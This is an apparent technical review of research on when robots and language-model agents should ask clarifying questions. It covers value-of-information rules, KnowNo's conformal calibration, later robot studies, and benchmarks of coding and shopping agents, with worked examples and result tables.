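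Most of the uncertainty trigger's questions were repeats, probably because a reply could settle the current choice without reducing the variation that the trigger measured. People rated EVOI significantly higher than random asking on all five survey statements, but significantly higher than the uncertainty trigger only on the statement about timing.

In simple grid worlds, the uncertainty trigger did worse than asking at random. The agent was very unsure where the goal was, but it could reach any goal from almost anywhere, so its uncertainty was only weakly related to the squares where it had to choose a direction. The trigger was also deterministic, so if it failed to fire in a situation where the agent needed help, it would fail there every time, whereas random asking would eventually produce a question.

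EVOI also asked fewer questions and scored significantly higher in a simulated block-pushing task. Myers and colleagues then ran the policy on a real Fetch robot arm, which pushed the cup to the goal. They used starting positions from which the method had already succeeded in simulation, and a simulated expert answered the questions. The test therefore shows that the policy transfers to hardware, but doesn't measure how often it works there.

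EVOI therefore beats random asking, which none of the CoinRun triggers clearly did. But its task was easier because the test preferences came from the same family as the training preferences, so the robot always had hypotheses close to the truth. EVOI cannot assign value to a question about a distinction that no hypothesis contains. The rival methods also chose their questions by simpler rules, so part of EVOI's advantage may come from better questions rather than better timing.

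### The same rule in language-model agents

A language model has no library of trained tasks, but it can write its own hypotheses about what the user wants. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash assign a probability to each possible intention, predict how a user with each intention would answer a closed question, and re-estimate the probabilities after each answer. The agent asks the question with the highest expected value of information (EVOI) if that value exceeds a stated penalty for asking, and otherwise acts.

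They tested it in four domains: guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, predicting which of three flights a user would prefer, and shopping online from a request with details removed. A correct animal guess earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis earned 10. At 90% confidence, asking more questions can therefore add at most 0.1 points on average for the animal and 1 point for the diagnosis, but a rule that stops asking at 90% stops at the same point in both tasks.

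In one pair of runs, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, the EVOI agent asked eight questions about the animal and correctly guessed an alpaca at 55% confidence. The agent using the 90% rule asked 17 and gave the same answer. In the diagnosis, the agent using the 90% rule stopped after nine questions with the wrong disease, while the EVOI agent asked four more and got it right.

Dong and colleagues also varied the cost of a question for Gemini-2.5-Flash on a mixture of the animal and diagnosis tasks. For each cost they found the best of the alternatives, which included confidence thresholds and fixed numbers of questions:

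| Cost per question | EVOI | Best tuned alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | −0.96 |

The paper reports gains of up to 1.36 points "in high-cost settings", but EVOI did not score highest at either of the two highest costs. At a cost of 0.20, it did worse than asking nothing. An agent with accurate estimates should not do worse than that on average, because it could always act without asking. This agent probably overestimated what its questions would achieve. The paper's full results for the same model, tasks and cost of 0.05 also show a smaller lead for EVOI, which scored 4.05 against 3.79 for a model prompted to judge for itself whether to ask.

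Dong and colleagues gave the alternatives one advantage by tuning them separately for each cost, while the EVOI agent needed no tuning. The EVOI agent still matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of the 20 conditions they tested. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.05, it scored 0.25 on flights, against 0.22 for the best alternative. In the web shop, it scored 0.52, against 0.54 for an agent that asked nothing.

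The models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less accurate for diseases. As with the robot's 99%, this matters because EVOI is calculated from the posterior, so errors in the posterior make EVOI less reliable.

### When one question is not enough

All these agents calculate EVOI as if the next question were the last. This assumption, which researchers call myopic, can make an agent stop asking too soon. Heckerman and colleagues point out that a pair of questions can be worth asking even when no single question is.

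Suppose two housemates, Ann and Ben, share the kitchen. The robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the jar is rubbish, a 10% chance that Ann treasures it and a 10% chance that Ben does. If it asks Ann and she says the jar isn't hers, the probability of "rubbish" rises to 0.8 / 0.9 = 89%. That is still below 95.2%, so the robot would leave the jar whatever she says. Asking Ann therefore has an EVOI of zero, as does asking Ben, so a myopic robot asks neither of them.

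If it asked both, it could safely discard the jar in the 80% of cases where both say no, which is worth 0.8. Each question subtracts 0.25, so the two together subtract at most 0.5.

A far-sighted agent finds this by including the option of asking again:

V(b) = max { maxₐ E[U(a)], max_q [ −c + Σᵣ P(r) · V(bᵣ) ] }

V(b) is the value of posterior b, c is the penalty for asking a question, and bᵣ is the posterior after reply r. If Ann says no, asking Ben is worth −0.25 + 0.89 = 0.64. Asking Ann first is therefore worth −0.25 + 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.33, which is better than leaving the jar, worth 0.

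Sequences are hard to evaluate because their number grows exponentially with the number of questions. Heckerman and colleagues propose a shortcut for when no question is worth asking on its own. The program ranks the questions by EVOI minus cost, then values the first two together, the first three together, and so on. If any of these sets is worth more than it costs, the program asks the first question and recalculates. Twenty yes-or-no questions have over a million combinations of answers, so for large sets the method treats the total weight of the evidence as approximately normally distributed.

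How much myopia matters depends on how the questions interact. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (2025) shows that looking two steps ahead captures what a second piece of information adds once the first is known, which one-step calculations miss. Heckerman and colleagues found little research on how much is lost through myopia. They cite a 1968 study in which myopia did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease.

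Myers and colleagues' robot makes two errors about the future that may partly cancel. Suppose it is approaching a fork, and a goal worth 1 point is equally likely to lie left or right. The trained policy turns the correct way under each hypothesis, so averaging the two values gives walking forward a value of 1. This is too optimistic, because without an answer the robot will guess correctly only half the time. The calculation is also too pessimistic, because it leaves out any questions the robot might ask later. When the robot reaches the fork, the EVOI rises to 0.5 and it asks, so the early estimate was too high only by the penalty for asking.

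### Planning around answers that come later

*AssistanceZero* (2025), which draws on work by Fern, Hadfield-Menell, Shah and their colleagues, describes an assistance game as a two-player game in which a user and an assistant act in a shared environment. Both receive the same reward, but the assistant doesn't know at first what earns it. Questions, replies and ordinary actions are all moves in the game, so from the start the assistant can plan around what it expects to learn, including from the user's later answers.

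For the jar, this can mean waiting. Suppose the robot is 90% sure the jar is rubbish, and the penalty for asking is 0.5 if it phones the owner at work but 0.05 if it asks when she comes home. The EVOI is 0.9, so a myopic robot phones and gains 0.4. A robot that plans ahead clears the rest of the counter, leaves the jar and asks in the evening, which gains 0.85 if the delay does no harm. A myopic agent can therefore ask too early as well as too little.

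An assistant can learn to ask without a trigger. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) trained a simulated assistant together with a "principal", the player who knew which objects to collect. The assistant learned to ask by moving into the principal's field of view. The principal answered by moving until it could see the object, then stepping closer only if the assistant should collect it. In a further experiment, human principals scored 4.2 on average with a trained assistant and 3.8 alone.

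Exact planning in assistance games is intractable for all but small problems. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues start from an assistance game but look only one step ahead, which they acknowledge is myopic. Their method does take the user's expected corrections into account. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.57 on the ambiguous factual questions with 3.6 questions and corrections in total, while the information-gain version needed 6.9 to reach 0.58. However, the method can't yet mix questions freely with physical work. In the household tests, the assistant asked all its questions before it started work, so it could not have cleared the counter first and saved the jar for the evening.

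## How do robots ask during a task, and what success rate can they promise?

Myers and colleagues' robots needed a numerical payoff for every action to decide whether to ask. A household robot that takes instructions in ordinary language seldom has these numbers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method that doesn't need them. The user chooses a success rate, such as 85%, and the robot asks often enough to reach it.

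### From an instruction to a question

Suppose someone tells a robot in an office kitchen to "place the bowl in the microwave", and there are a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. KnowNo gives a language model a written description of the scene, the instruction, and a few examples from other scenes. The model writes four possible next actions. The program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles the list and labels it A to E. It then asks the model which option is correct and uses the probability of each letter as that option's score. The scores might be:

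| Option | Score |
|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.58 |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.27 |
| Put the plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.08 |
| An option not listed here | 0.05 |
| Put the metal bowl in the recycling bin | 0.02 |

KnowNo keeps every option that reaches a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.10, two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If only one remained, the robot would carry it out. If none of the options offered is right, the person stops the robot. But if the list includes "an option not listed here", the person can choose that and say what to do.

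The program scores letters rather than full sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length. When Ren and colleagues scored full sentences, the robot's rate of asking for help on instructions with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", rose from 79% to 100%.

### How conformal prediction sets the cut-off

A language model's scores are not reliable probabilities, so a designer can't simply assume that an option scoring 0.10 is right 10% of the time. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, sets the cut-off from examples with known answers. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration scenarios, each with a scene, an instruction and the action that the person wanted. For each scenario they calculated

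κ = 1 − score of the correct option

A high κ means that the model gave the correct option little weight. The program sorts the 400 values from smallest to largest and finds the one at position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where N is the number of scenarios, ε is the failure rate that the user will accept, and the brackets mean "round up". For a success rate of 85%, this is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so the program takes the 341st value, called q̂. If q̂ is 0.90, KnowNo keeps every option that scores at least 1 − 0.90 = 0.10.

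This works because the κ of a new scenario from the same source as the other 400 is equally likely to have any rank among the 401 values. The chance that it is no larger than q̂ is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%. When κ is no larger than q̂, the correct option reaches the cut-off, and the robot either carries it out or offers it to the person, who picks it.

The argument holds even if the scores are inaccurate. A poor model often gives the correct option a low score, which lowers the cut-off, so more options pass and the robot asks more often. In the kitchen tasks, GPT-3.5 was biased towards the options labelled D and E. KnowNo still produced correct plans 87% of the time with GPT-3.5, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2.

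The 85% success rate is an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set of 400 scenarios would give a lower rate. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrated to a stricter level, so that 99% of calibration sets would reach the target rate. With 400 scenarios and a target of 85%, that means calibrating for about 89%.

Unlike the expected value of information, KnowNo's rule does not depend on the stakes. Suppose the kitchen robot scores "discard the jar" at 0.97 and "leave the jar" at 0.03. With a cut-off of 0.10, it discards the jar without asking, however much the owner would mind losing it.

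### Plans with several steps

A robot that is right 85% of the time at each of five independent steps completes all five only 44% of the time. KnowNo avoids this by calibrating on whole tasks. It gives each calibration task the lowest score that the correct action received at any step. If the correct actions scored 0.60, 0.20 and 0.45, the task scores 0.20 and its κ is 0.80. The resulting cut-off lets through the correct action at every step in at least 85% of tasks.

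During a task, the robot sees only the current step, but it can apply the same cut-off at each step because the lowest score reaches the cut-off exactly when all the scores do. The guarantee still holds if a wrong action leads to scenes unlike those in the calibration tasks, where every earlier action was correct, because the task has already failed by then.

### What the experiments found

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo with a simulated arm moving blocks and bowls, a real arm sorting toy food, a mobile robot in an office kitchen, and a pair of arms passing objects:

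| Task | What was unclear | Target | Correct plans | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, unusual names ("receptacle") | Wording | 85% | Near target | 18% |
| Blocks, vague numbers ("a few") | Wording | 85% | Near target | 79% |
| Blocks, vague positions ("next to") | Which side the person had in mind | 85% | Near target | 69% |
| Sorting toy food | Which foods the person likes | 75% | 76% | 58% of steps |
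| Office kitchen | A mixture | 85% | 87% | 67% |
| Two arms | Often which arm to use | 85% | 84% | 92% |

The main comparison was between KnowNo and a simpler rule that adds options in order of score until their total passes a set level. When both methods produced equally good plans, KnowNo asked on 58% of steps in the food task, against 72% for the simpler rule, and in 67% of kitchen tasks, against 81%. Across all the experiments, KnowNo asked 10 to 24 percentage points less often, with the largest reduction in the more ambiguous block tasks. Without asking, the robot planned correctly in only 41% of the food trials and 62% of the kitchen tasks.

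The target success rate applies to a robot's plans, so a robot can still fail a task by dropping something. In the kitchen, the robot's movements succeeded about 86% of the time, so it completed only about 76% of the tasks.

Only the food task depended on a person's tastes. The researchers invented a person who liked most healthy food but not peaches, and who disliked doughnuts and Skittles. The instructions gave some of these preferences, and the robot had to infer the others or ask, for instance, "Do you like peanut butter or not?" It asked at least once in 92% of the 50 trials. Calibration and testing both used this person's answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how the robot would do with a new owner.

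The other tasks mostly tested whether the robot could work out what an instruction referred to. "Receptacle" is just an odd word for a bowl. "Next to" is closer to a preference, because the person wanted one particular side, but the researchers picked that side at random. The kitchen instructions included "put the Coke in the drawer", where there were two drawers, and "bring me a cola", where Coke and Pepsi were equally welcome. Anyone who knows that metal is dangerous in a microwave can settle the question about the bowl without asking, and Ivanova and colleagues would class it as a safety gap.

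A robot can also succeed without detecting an ambiguity. In one kitchen scenario, the robot was told to "put the soda in the drawer", but there were two sodas, a Coke and a Sprite, and two drawers. KnowNo kept only one option, the Coke in the top drawer. This happened to be what the person wanted, so it counted as a success, but Ren and colleagues attributed the choice to the language model's bias towards top drawers.

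### When the guarantee lapses

The 85% is an average over all scenarios, so a robot can meet it while failing every scenario of a rare kind. Suppose 95% of a robot's tasks are ordinary and it succeeds at 90% of them, while the other 5% involve unfamiliar objects and it fails them all. Its overall success rate is 0.95 × 90% = 85.5%, which meets the target. If it moves to a home where 30% of tasks involve unfamiliar objects, the rate falls to 63%. The guarantee does not cover this move, because the guarantee requires new scenarios to come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

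The jar of sourdough starter would be one of the unfamiliar objects. If the language model classifies it as spoiled food with high confidence, "discard" may be the only option that reaches the cut-off, and the robot won't ask. The extra "not listed here" option offers little protection because it has to reach the same cut-off. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold for unfamiliar objects, which are the ones the robot most needs to ask about.

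Tests with milder novelty have gone better. Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, ran KnowNo on 100 kitchen scenarios with objects and instructions absent from calibration. The target success rate was 85%, and KnowNo achieved 80% with GPT-3.5 and 85% with GPT-4. With 100 trials, the GPT-3.5 shortfall could be due to chance. KnowNo asked more often than it did on ordinary scenarios with GPT-3.5 (86% against 74.5%) but less often with GPT-4 (61% against 72%), so unfamiliar scenes did not consistently prompt more questions. These scenarios put new items in a familiar kind of task, which is a much smaller change than introducing an object whose value to its owner contradicts its appearance.

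The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the text given to the language model describes the scene accurately. If the robot asks in 67% of tasks and the person picks the wrong option 5% of the time, the success rate can fall by about three percentage points.

### Recalibrating, and allowing for change

The most direct remedy is to calibrate again in the new home. Ren and colleagues expect a robot could collect the scenarios by interacting with its user, who would say what they really wanted. The researchers took about an hour and a half to label 400 examples for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

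A smaller calibration set can work. The formula needs only six scenarios for a target of 85% and 19 for 95%, if the user accepts a success rate that holds on average over possible calibration sets. But with six scenarios, q̂ is the worst of the six values, so one difficult example can make the robot ask about nearly everything. Recalibration suits a lasting change, such as a new kitchen with its own routines, but it would come too late to help with the first jar.

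Another remedy is to allow for change in advance. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes robust conformal prediction, which stays valid as long as the new distribution is within a stated distance of the old one. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If the total variation is at most 5 percentage points, a cut-off calibrated for 90% still gives at least 85%. If it could be 15 points, guaranteeing the same 85% would require calibrating for 100%, which means keeping every option and asking every time. The designer also has to know the distance, which can be estimated from data on the new situations, but a robot handling a jar for the first time has no such data.

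### Later tests and more selective questions

A robot can achieve a high success rate by asking about everything, so Liang and colleagues also measured how often KnowNo asked about clear instructions, and how often it was wrong or overconfident when it went ahead without asking.

Their own method, introspective planning, gives the language model examples of good reasoning. For each of 400 tasks, people mark the acceptable options and the model writes an explanation of why those options are right. Given a new instruction, the program finds the three most similar tasks and shows their explanations to the model, which then reasons about the new case. The model can either list the acceptable options itself or score them for conformal prediction. These are the results with GPT-4 on 200 kitchen tasks that included safety hazards, with a target of 85% for the two conformal methods:

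| | KnowNo | Introspective, conformal | Introspective, direct list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right action among the options kept | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Asked for help | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Asked although the instruction was clear | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Wrong or overconfident when it didn't ask | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Kept exactly the acceptable options | 37.5% | 58.0% | 93.0% |

KnowNo asked for help on about half of the clear instructions, yet when it acted without asking, it was wrong more than a third of the time. Its guarantee allows this error rate because it limits the failure rate across all tasks, not the rate among tasks where the robot doesn't ask. Its questions were often poor too. On a separate set of safety-critical tasks, its options included an unsafe one 64% of the time, so it might well offer the metal bowl as a serious choice.

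Introspective planning did best when the model simply listed the acceptable options, but that version has no statistical guarantee. Liang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between performance and assurance. The model's written answer seems a better guide to what it can work out than the probabilities it assigns to the option letters. Neither version can tell kinds of uncertainty apart, such as uncertainty about what the user prefers and uncertainty about what the robot perceives.

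Training the language model to account for the cut-off can also reduce needless questions. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) adds a penalty whenever the correct action and a rival both reach the cut-off. The penalty grows with how far the strongest rival's score is above the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.10 and the strongest rival scores 0.25, the difference is 0.15, and training lowers the rival's score.

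They tested this on a small model, Gemma3-1B, which directed an agent around a grid with instructions such as "pick up the yellow ball". At a target of 95%, the model asked questions on 12.7% of steps after ordinary fine-tuning and on 9.7% after the new training. With the new training, the agent finished about half its missions without help, up from 41%. Both versions produced correct plans in 98.7% of missions. The newly trained model was also tested, without new calibration, in a different grid with traffic cones, hydrants and cars, and it still produced correct plans in 98.1% of 80 missions. However, the second grid was smaller and the types of mission were the same.

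KnowNo's main result has therefore held up where its assumptions apply. In Liang and colleagues' four tests on scenarios like the calibration set, it succeeded 83% to 84.5% of the time, slightly below the 85% target but within sampling error. Its claim to ask sparingly has held up less well, because the simple rule it beat asked even more often. Ren, Liang and their colleagues also measured how often it asked with PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all from 2023 or earlier. A stronger model would probably score the right option higher and leave fewer plausible alternatives, but the guarantee would still depend on calibration scenarios that resemble the robot's work.

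### Teams of robots

Extending KnowNo to a team is difficult because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each robot can choose among 28 actions, two robots have 784 combinations and 15 robots have about 5 × 10²¹. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) has the robots choose in turn. Each robot's language model is given the choices made so far and scores only that robot's 28 actions. Calibration uses the lowest score across all robots and steps, so the success rate applies to the whole team's plan.

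In 110 simulated household missions with teams of up to 15 robots, the method produced correct plans 94.6% of the time for a target of 90%, and 96.6% for a target of 95%. With GPT-3.5, it needed help on 4.4% of decisions at the lower target and 8.1% at the higher one. With two robots, Llama 3-8b and a 90% target, it asked on 8% of decisions, while a central planner that scored every joint action asked on 30%.

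A robot that is unsure can first have its teammates choose again in a different order. This removed the need to ask a person in two of the five missions where Wang and colleagues tried it. In one of them, the first robot was unsure whether to go to a water bottle or to the closed fridge that contained it. The person had already made their wishes clear by specifying where to take the bottle. The low rates of asking therefore show that the method can handle planning problems, but we can't infer much from them about how often a team would need to ask about preferences.

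### Robots that turn language directly into movement

KnowNo needs a short list of actions described in words, and vision-language-action models have no such list to score. *Ask-to-Clarify* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts a small vision-language model in front of the part that moves the arm. If an instruction is ambiguous, the small model outputs a marker that pauses the arm and starts a dialogue. It outputs a different marker if the instruction is clear, and it can refuse if the object isn't there.

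One robot was trained on 1,150 synthetic dialogues and tested on 11 real tasks, with 20 trials each. For example, a person asks for "the fruit" on a plate when there are several fruits, and the robot has to find out which one they mean. The robot completed 82.7% of the trials from ambiguous instructions. The vision-language-action model π0 completed 79.1% when given clear instructions from the start, so most of the robot's failures probably came from handling objects. On the hardest task, dropping a cube through a slot, the robot succeeded half the time.

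When Lin and colleagues let movement training change their robot's language model, the model lost the ability to ask altogether, so they froze it before teaching the arm to move. Their robot has no calibrated success rate. Its training dialogues covered the same four types of task as the tests, mostly choices between visible objects of different colours or kinds, so a good result on those tests doesn't show that the robot would question an instruction to throw out a jar.

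Other work from 2026 improves the question or changes who answers it. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) chooses questions that are both informative and easy to answer, since a confusing question can produce a wrong reply. *PICA* (2026) trains a robot to call a larger AI model when its movements are going badly. The larger model can help the robot recover from a failed grasp, but it has no information about the owner's preferences either. *CLARA* (2026) found that vision-language models tend to overestimate their ability to interpret vague commands, and that clarifying questions brought the results closer to what users intended. It leaves working robots to future research.

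A more basic problem is that instructions have limited influence on what many vision-language-action models do. *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) reports that these models can fail at tasks they are physically able to do because people word requests naturally and leave details implicit. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) tested π0.5, the model that reached for the original fruit in Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiments, with no instruction. In a set of tasks where the scene made the goal fairly obvious, it still completed 31.6%, compared with 91.0% when it had the instruction. In a set where the scene left the goal open, it completed 5.8% without an instruction. If a robot infers its task from the scene like this, an unclear instruction gives it no reason to stop.

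In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried to make such robots hold still when they had no meaningful instruction. Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the prompt stopped none of the six models they tested. A separate check, which held the robot still if its first planned movements were nearly the same as those it would make for an empty instruction, worked for five of the six. A model fine-tuned to stay still no longer completed tasks nobody had asked for, but it sometimes moved anyway and still started on impossible instructions.

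## How well do language-model assistants judge when to ask?

A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, depends heavily on the wording of a request because the code seldom shows what its owner wants changed. Suppose a developer asks one to "remove the duplicate customers" from a database. Sixty records are exact copies of others, and another 120 share an email address with a different record but have a different name. Under one reward hypothesis, each email address belongs to one customer, so the agent should delete those 120 as well. Under another, couples and colleagues share addresses, so deleting the 120 would erase real customers.

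The request is underspecified, meaning it leaves out something the agent needs to know. Deleting the sixty exact copies makes sense under both hypotheses, but whether to delete the other 120 records depends on which hypothesis is true. Testing won't settle this, because the script runs equally well whether it deletes those records or keeps them. The database's documentation might contain a rule. If it doesn't, the agent should delete the exact copies and ask about the rest.

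### Deleting facts from long tasks

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice missing information. It took tasks that agents could at least partly complete and deleted some of the instructions. The tasks came from three benchmarks: SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fix real faults in large programs; TheAgentCompany, where they do office work in a simulated software company; and MCP-Atlas, where they choose and combine software tools.

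A language model first divided each set of instructions into pieces, such as the goal, a limit to respect or the file to use. It rated how critical each piece was and how easily an agent could guess it, using 0, 0.5 or 1, and ranked the pieces by

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

An essential file name that nobody could guess receives a score of 1, and one that an agent might guess receives 0.5. The program deleted one or two pieces from each task, and agents then attempted the shortened versions several times. Of the 285 versions in the final benchmark, agents always failed 121, had mixed results on 94, and reliably completed 70 by inferring what was missing.

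Pu and colleagues then gave agents a tool called ask_user. It sends the agent's question to another language model that plays the user and has the original instructions. The simulated user answers questions about the deleted pieces and otherwise tells the agent to use its judgement. An agent succeeds on a task if at least one of three attempts passes:

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro: trials in which it asked | Success without and with the tool | TheAgentCompany: trials in which it asked | Success without and with the tool |
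|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69.0% → 91.0% | 87% | 33.8% → 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79.0% → 79.0% | 79% | 29.4% → 35.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 69.0% → 73.0% | 18% | 31.7% → 36.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73.0% → 72.0% | 32% | 31.8% → 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not reported | not reported | 48% | 31.8% → 38.9% |

GPT-5.2 gained 22 points on SWE-Bench Pro by asking questions. Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score there without the question-asking tool and gained nothing from it. Sonnet asked in 79% of its trials on TheAgentCompany, so it doesn't generally avoid asking. Perhaps existing code offers so many plausible defaults that the agent doesn't detect missing information.

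Allowing three attempts hides part of the value of asking. If a request has two equally likely readings and the agent guesses afresh each time, the chance that at least one attempt follows the right reading is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

Asking could then add at most 12.5 points to the score. A developer who runs the agent on the database once has a 50% chance of getting the wrong result, so a question would help that developer much more than the possible gain in benchmark score indicates.

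Gemini 3 Pro gained the most per question on TheAgentCompany, at 0.24 percentage points, compared with 0.04 for GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 gained more in total. A high gain per question may mean that an agent judges well when to ask, or it may mean that the agent asks only when the need is obvious. How often an agent should ask depends on how much an interruption burdens the user, which Pu and colleagues did not quantify.

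How many questions Sonnet 4.5 asked depended on how the user was described. Across 300 trials on MCP-Atlas, it asked 124 questions when the user was described as a busy executive, 186 with no description, and 266 when the user was described as waiting to answer. The question-asking tool raised its partial-credit score by 16.7, 23.3 and 25.6 points respectively. The first 62 additional questions therefore added 6.6 points, while the next 80 added only 2.3. This suggests that Sonnet can at least roughly identify which questions matter most.

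A language-model judge found that GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, and that Gemini 3 Flash asked too little in 31% of its trials with questions. Agents often made a confident wrong assumption when Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" instead of deleting it. The final benchmark only deletes details, and those gaps may be easier to notice. Newer models have since replaced all five tested, so these scores describe the state of the art at the start of 2026.

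### Which missing facts matter

An agent that knows something is missing still has to choose what to ask. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured which kinds of missing information most hurt an agent's work on software. They had GPT-5 rewrite reports of real software faults, leaving out one to three kinds of information. An agent built on an open model, Seed OSS 36B, then worked on 700 of the rewritten reports. It fixed 43.8% of the faults with the full reports and 23.7% with the incomplete ones.

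The researchers estimated the effect of each kind of information with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding one item across combinations of the others. Error information, such as a message showing where the program crashed, had the highest value at 0.183, followed by details of how to make the repair at 0.098, the expected behaviour at 0.057 and outside references at 0.036. The ranking is tentative because the confidence intervals overlap.

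Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that the facts people omit most often are not the ones that matter most, but their figures conflict. Their table lists error information as missing from 65% of badly underspecified reports and expected behaviour from 33%, while their text reverses the two percentages. If the table is right, people most often omit the information that matters most.

Error information is also a matter of fact, and an agent can sometimes find it by running the program. Expected behaviour is closer to a preference, but it may matter little in these tests because they involve repairing faults, where people usually agree on what a working program should do. In the customer database, however, the agent doesn't know what behaviour is expected.

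The researchers used their ranking to train CLARITI, a model with eight billion parameters that asks questions before the coding agent starts. Its training rewards four qualities equally: the questions should avoid repeating what the report already contains, differ from one another and from stock questions, be answerable, and concern the most useful kinds of information. On 250 incomplete reports, the results were:

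| Who asked | Faults fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI and GPT-5 differ by only three faults out of 250, so CLARITI's main advantage is that it asks fewer questions. When one report described unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces came from explicit characters or from the typesetting program's internal spacing, which the person reporting the fault probably wouldn't know.

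Even so, only about 37% of either model's questions could be answered from the full report. Removing the reward for answerability cut the repair rate to 24.4%, almost as low as when the agent asked nothing. Useless questions may have distracted the agent as well as wasting the user's time. Every report in this test was missing information, so the experiment tested how well the models chose questions more than how well they decided whether to ask.

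### Rewarding questions that reveal the goal

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to make that decision while another agent works. After the agent uses a tool and sees the result, the small model either asks the user a question or stays silent. Its reward for asking is

(1/L) × [log P(goal | conversation, question, reply) − log P(goal | conversation)]

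The goal is a written statement of what the user wants. A question's score is the increase it produces in the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) that the model gives to that exact text. If the average rises from −1.2 to −0.9, the question scores 0.3. Staying silent scores zero, and a question that makes the goal harder to predict scores less than zero.

A simulated user who volunteered everything would make even a vague question look useful. Deng and colleagues therefore used one that revealed details only in reply to specific, relevant questions. They trained the model on 500 simulated conversations with shop customers, then tested it on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks with five different agents:

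| Who asked | Average success | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 23.6% | 0 |
| Untrained model with 8 billion parameters | 23.0% | 2.6 |
| Trained model with 1.7 billion parameters | 27.3% | 1.2 |

The trained model added only 0.3 steps to the average task, because some questions saved the agent work later. Most of the improvement came from the airline tasks, where average success rose by 5.4 points, or about three tasks out of 50, compared with 1.4 points on the shop tasks.

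Knowing the full goal would have helped the weakest agents little more than the trained model's questions did. When Deng and colleagues gave one of these agents, Qwen3-8B, the full goal from the start, its success rate rose only from 15.4% to 18.0%. It reached 17.8% when the trained model asked questions, so nearly all its remaining failures had causes other than an unclear goal.

Like other measures of information gain, the reward can be high for a question whose answer changes nothing the agent does. Under Dong and colleagues' value-of-information rule, the agent would not ask such a question. Calculating the reward also requires knowing the user's true goal during training.

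### Separating an unclear request from a hard task

A shopping agent might report low confidence because the shop has hundreds of similar shirts, or because the customer never mentioned a size. The agent needs to ask the customer a question only in the second case. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent report two numbers at every step instead of one. The first is its confidence in its next action. The second is its uncertainty about the request, on a scale from 0 (the request is complete) through 0.5 (the customer probably has an unstated preference) to 1 (critical details are missing). The agent must ask if the second number reaches 0.5.

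The method needs only a change to the prompt, so it works with models whose internal probabilities are not public. Matsnev tested it with five models, including GPT-5.1, on shopping tasks and on simulated household tasks. He stripped details from half of each set, so that a request might become "put a mug somewhere". To measure how well agents recognised the incomplete requests, he used the F1 score:

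F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concerned incomplete requests, counting at most one question per task. Recall is the share of incomplete requests that it asked about. On the household tasks, average F1 rose to 0.68, compared with 0.39 when the agent was prompted for a single confidence score and 0.50 when it was also reminded of its earlier scores.

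These gains of 73% and 36% look less impressive when compared with an agent that asks about every request. Half of the requests were incomplete, so that agent would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Accuracy is a better measure here because the same agent would score only 50%. Matsnev's method averaged 68% accuracy on the household tasks but only 49% on the shopping tasks, no better than chance. GPT-5.1 asked about only 10.5% of the incomplete shopping requests.

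The longer prompt may also have distracted the agents from their work. The average success rate across the five models and five sets of tasks fell from 28.6% with the single score to 27.0% with the two numbers. Matsnev found that failing agents often spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on what to do next.

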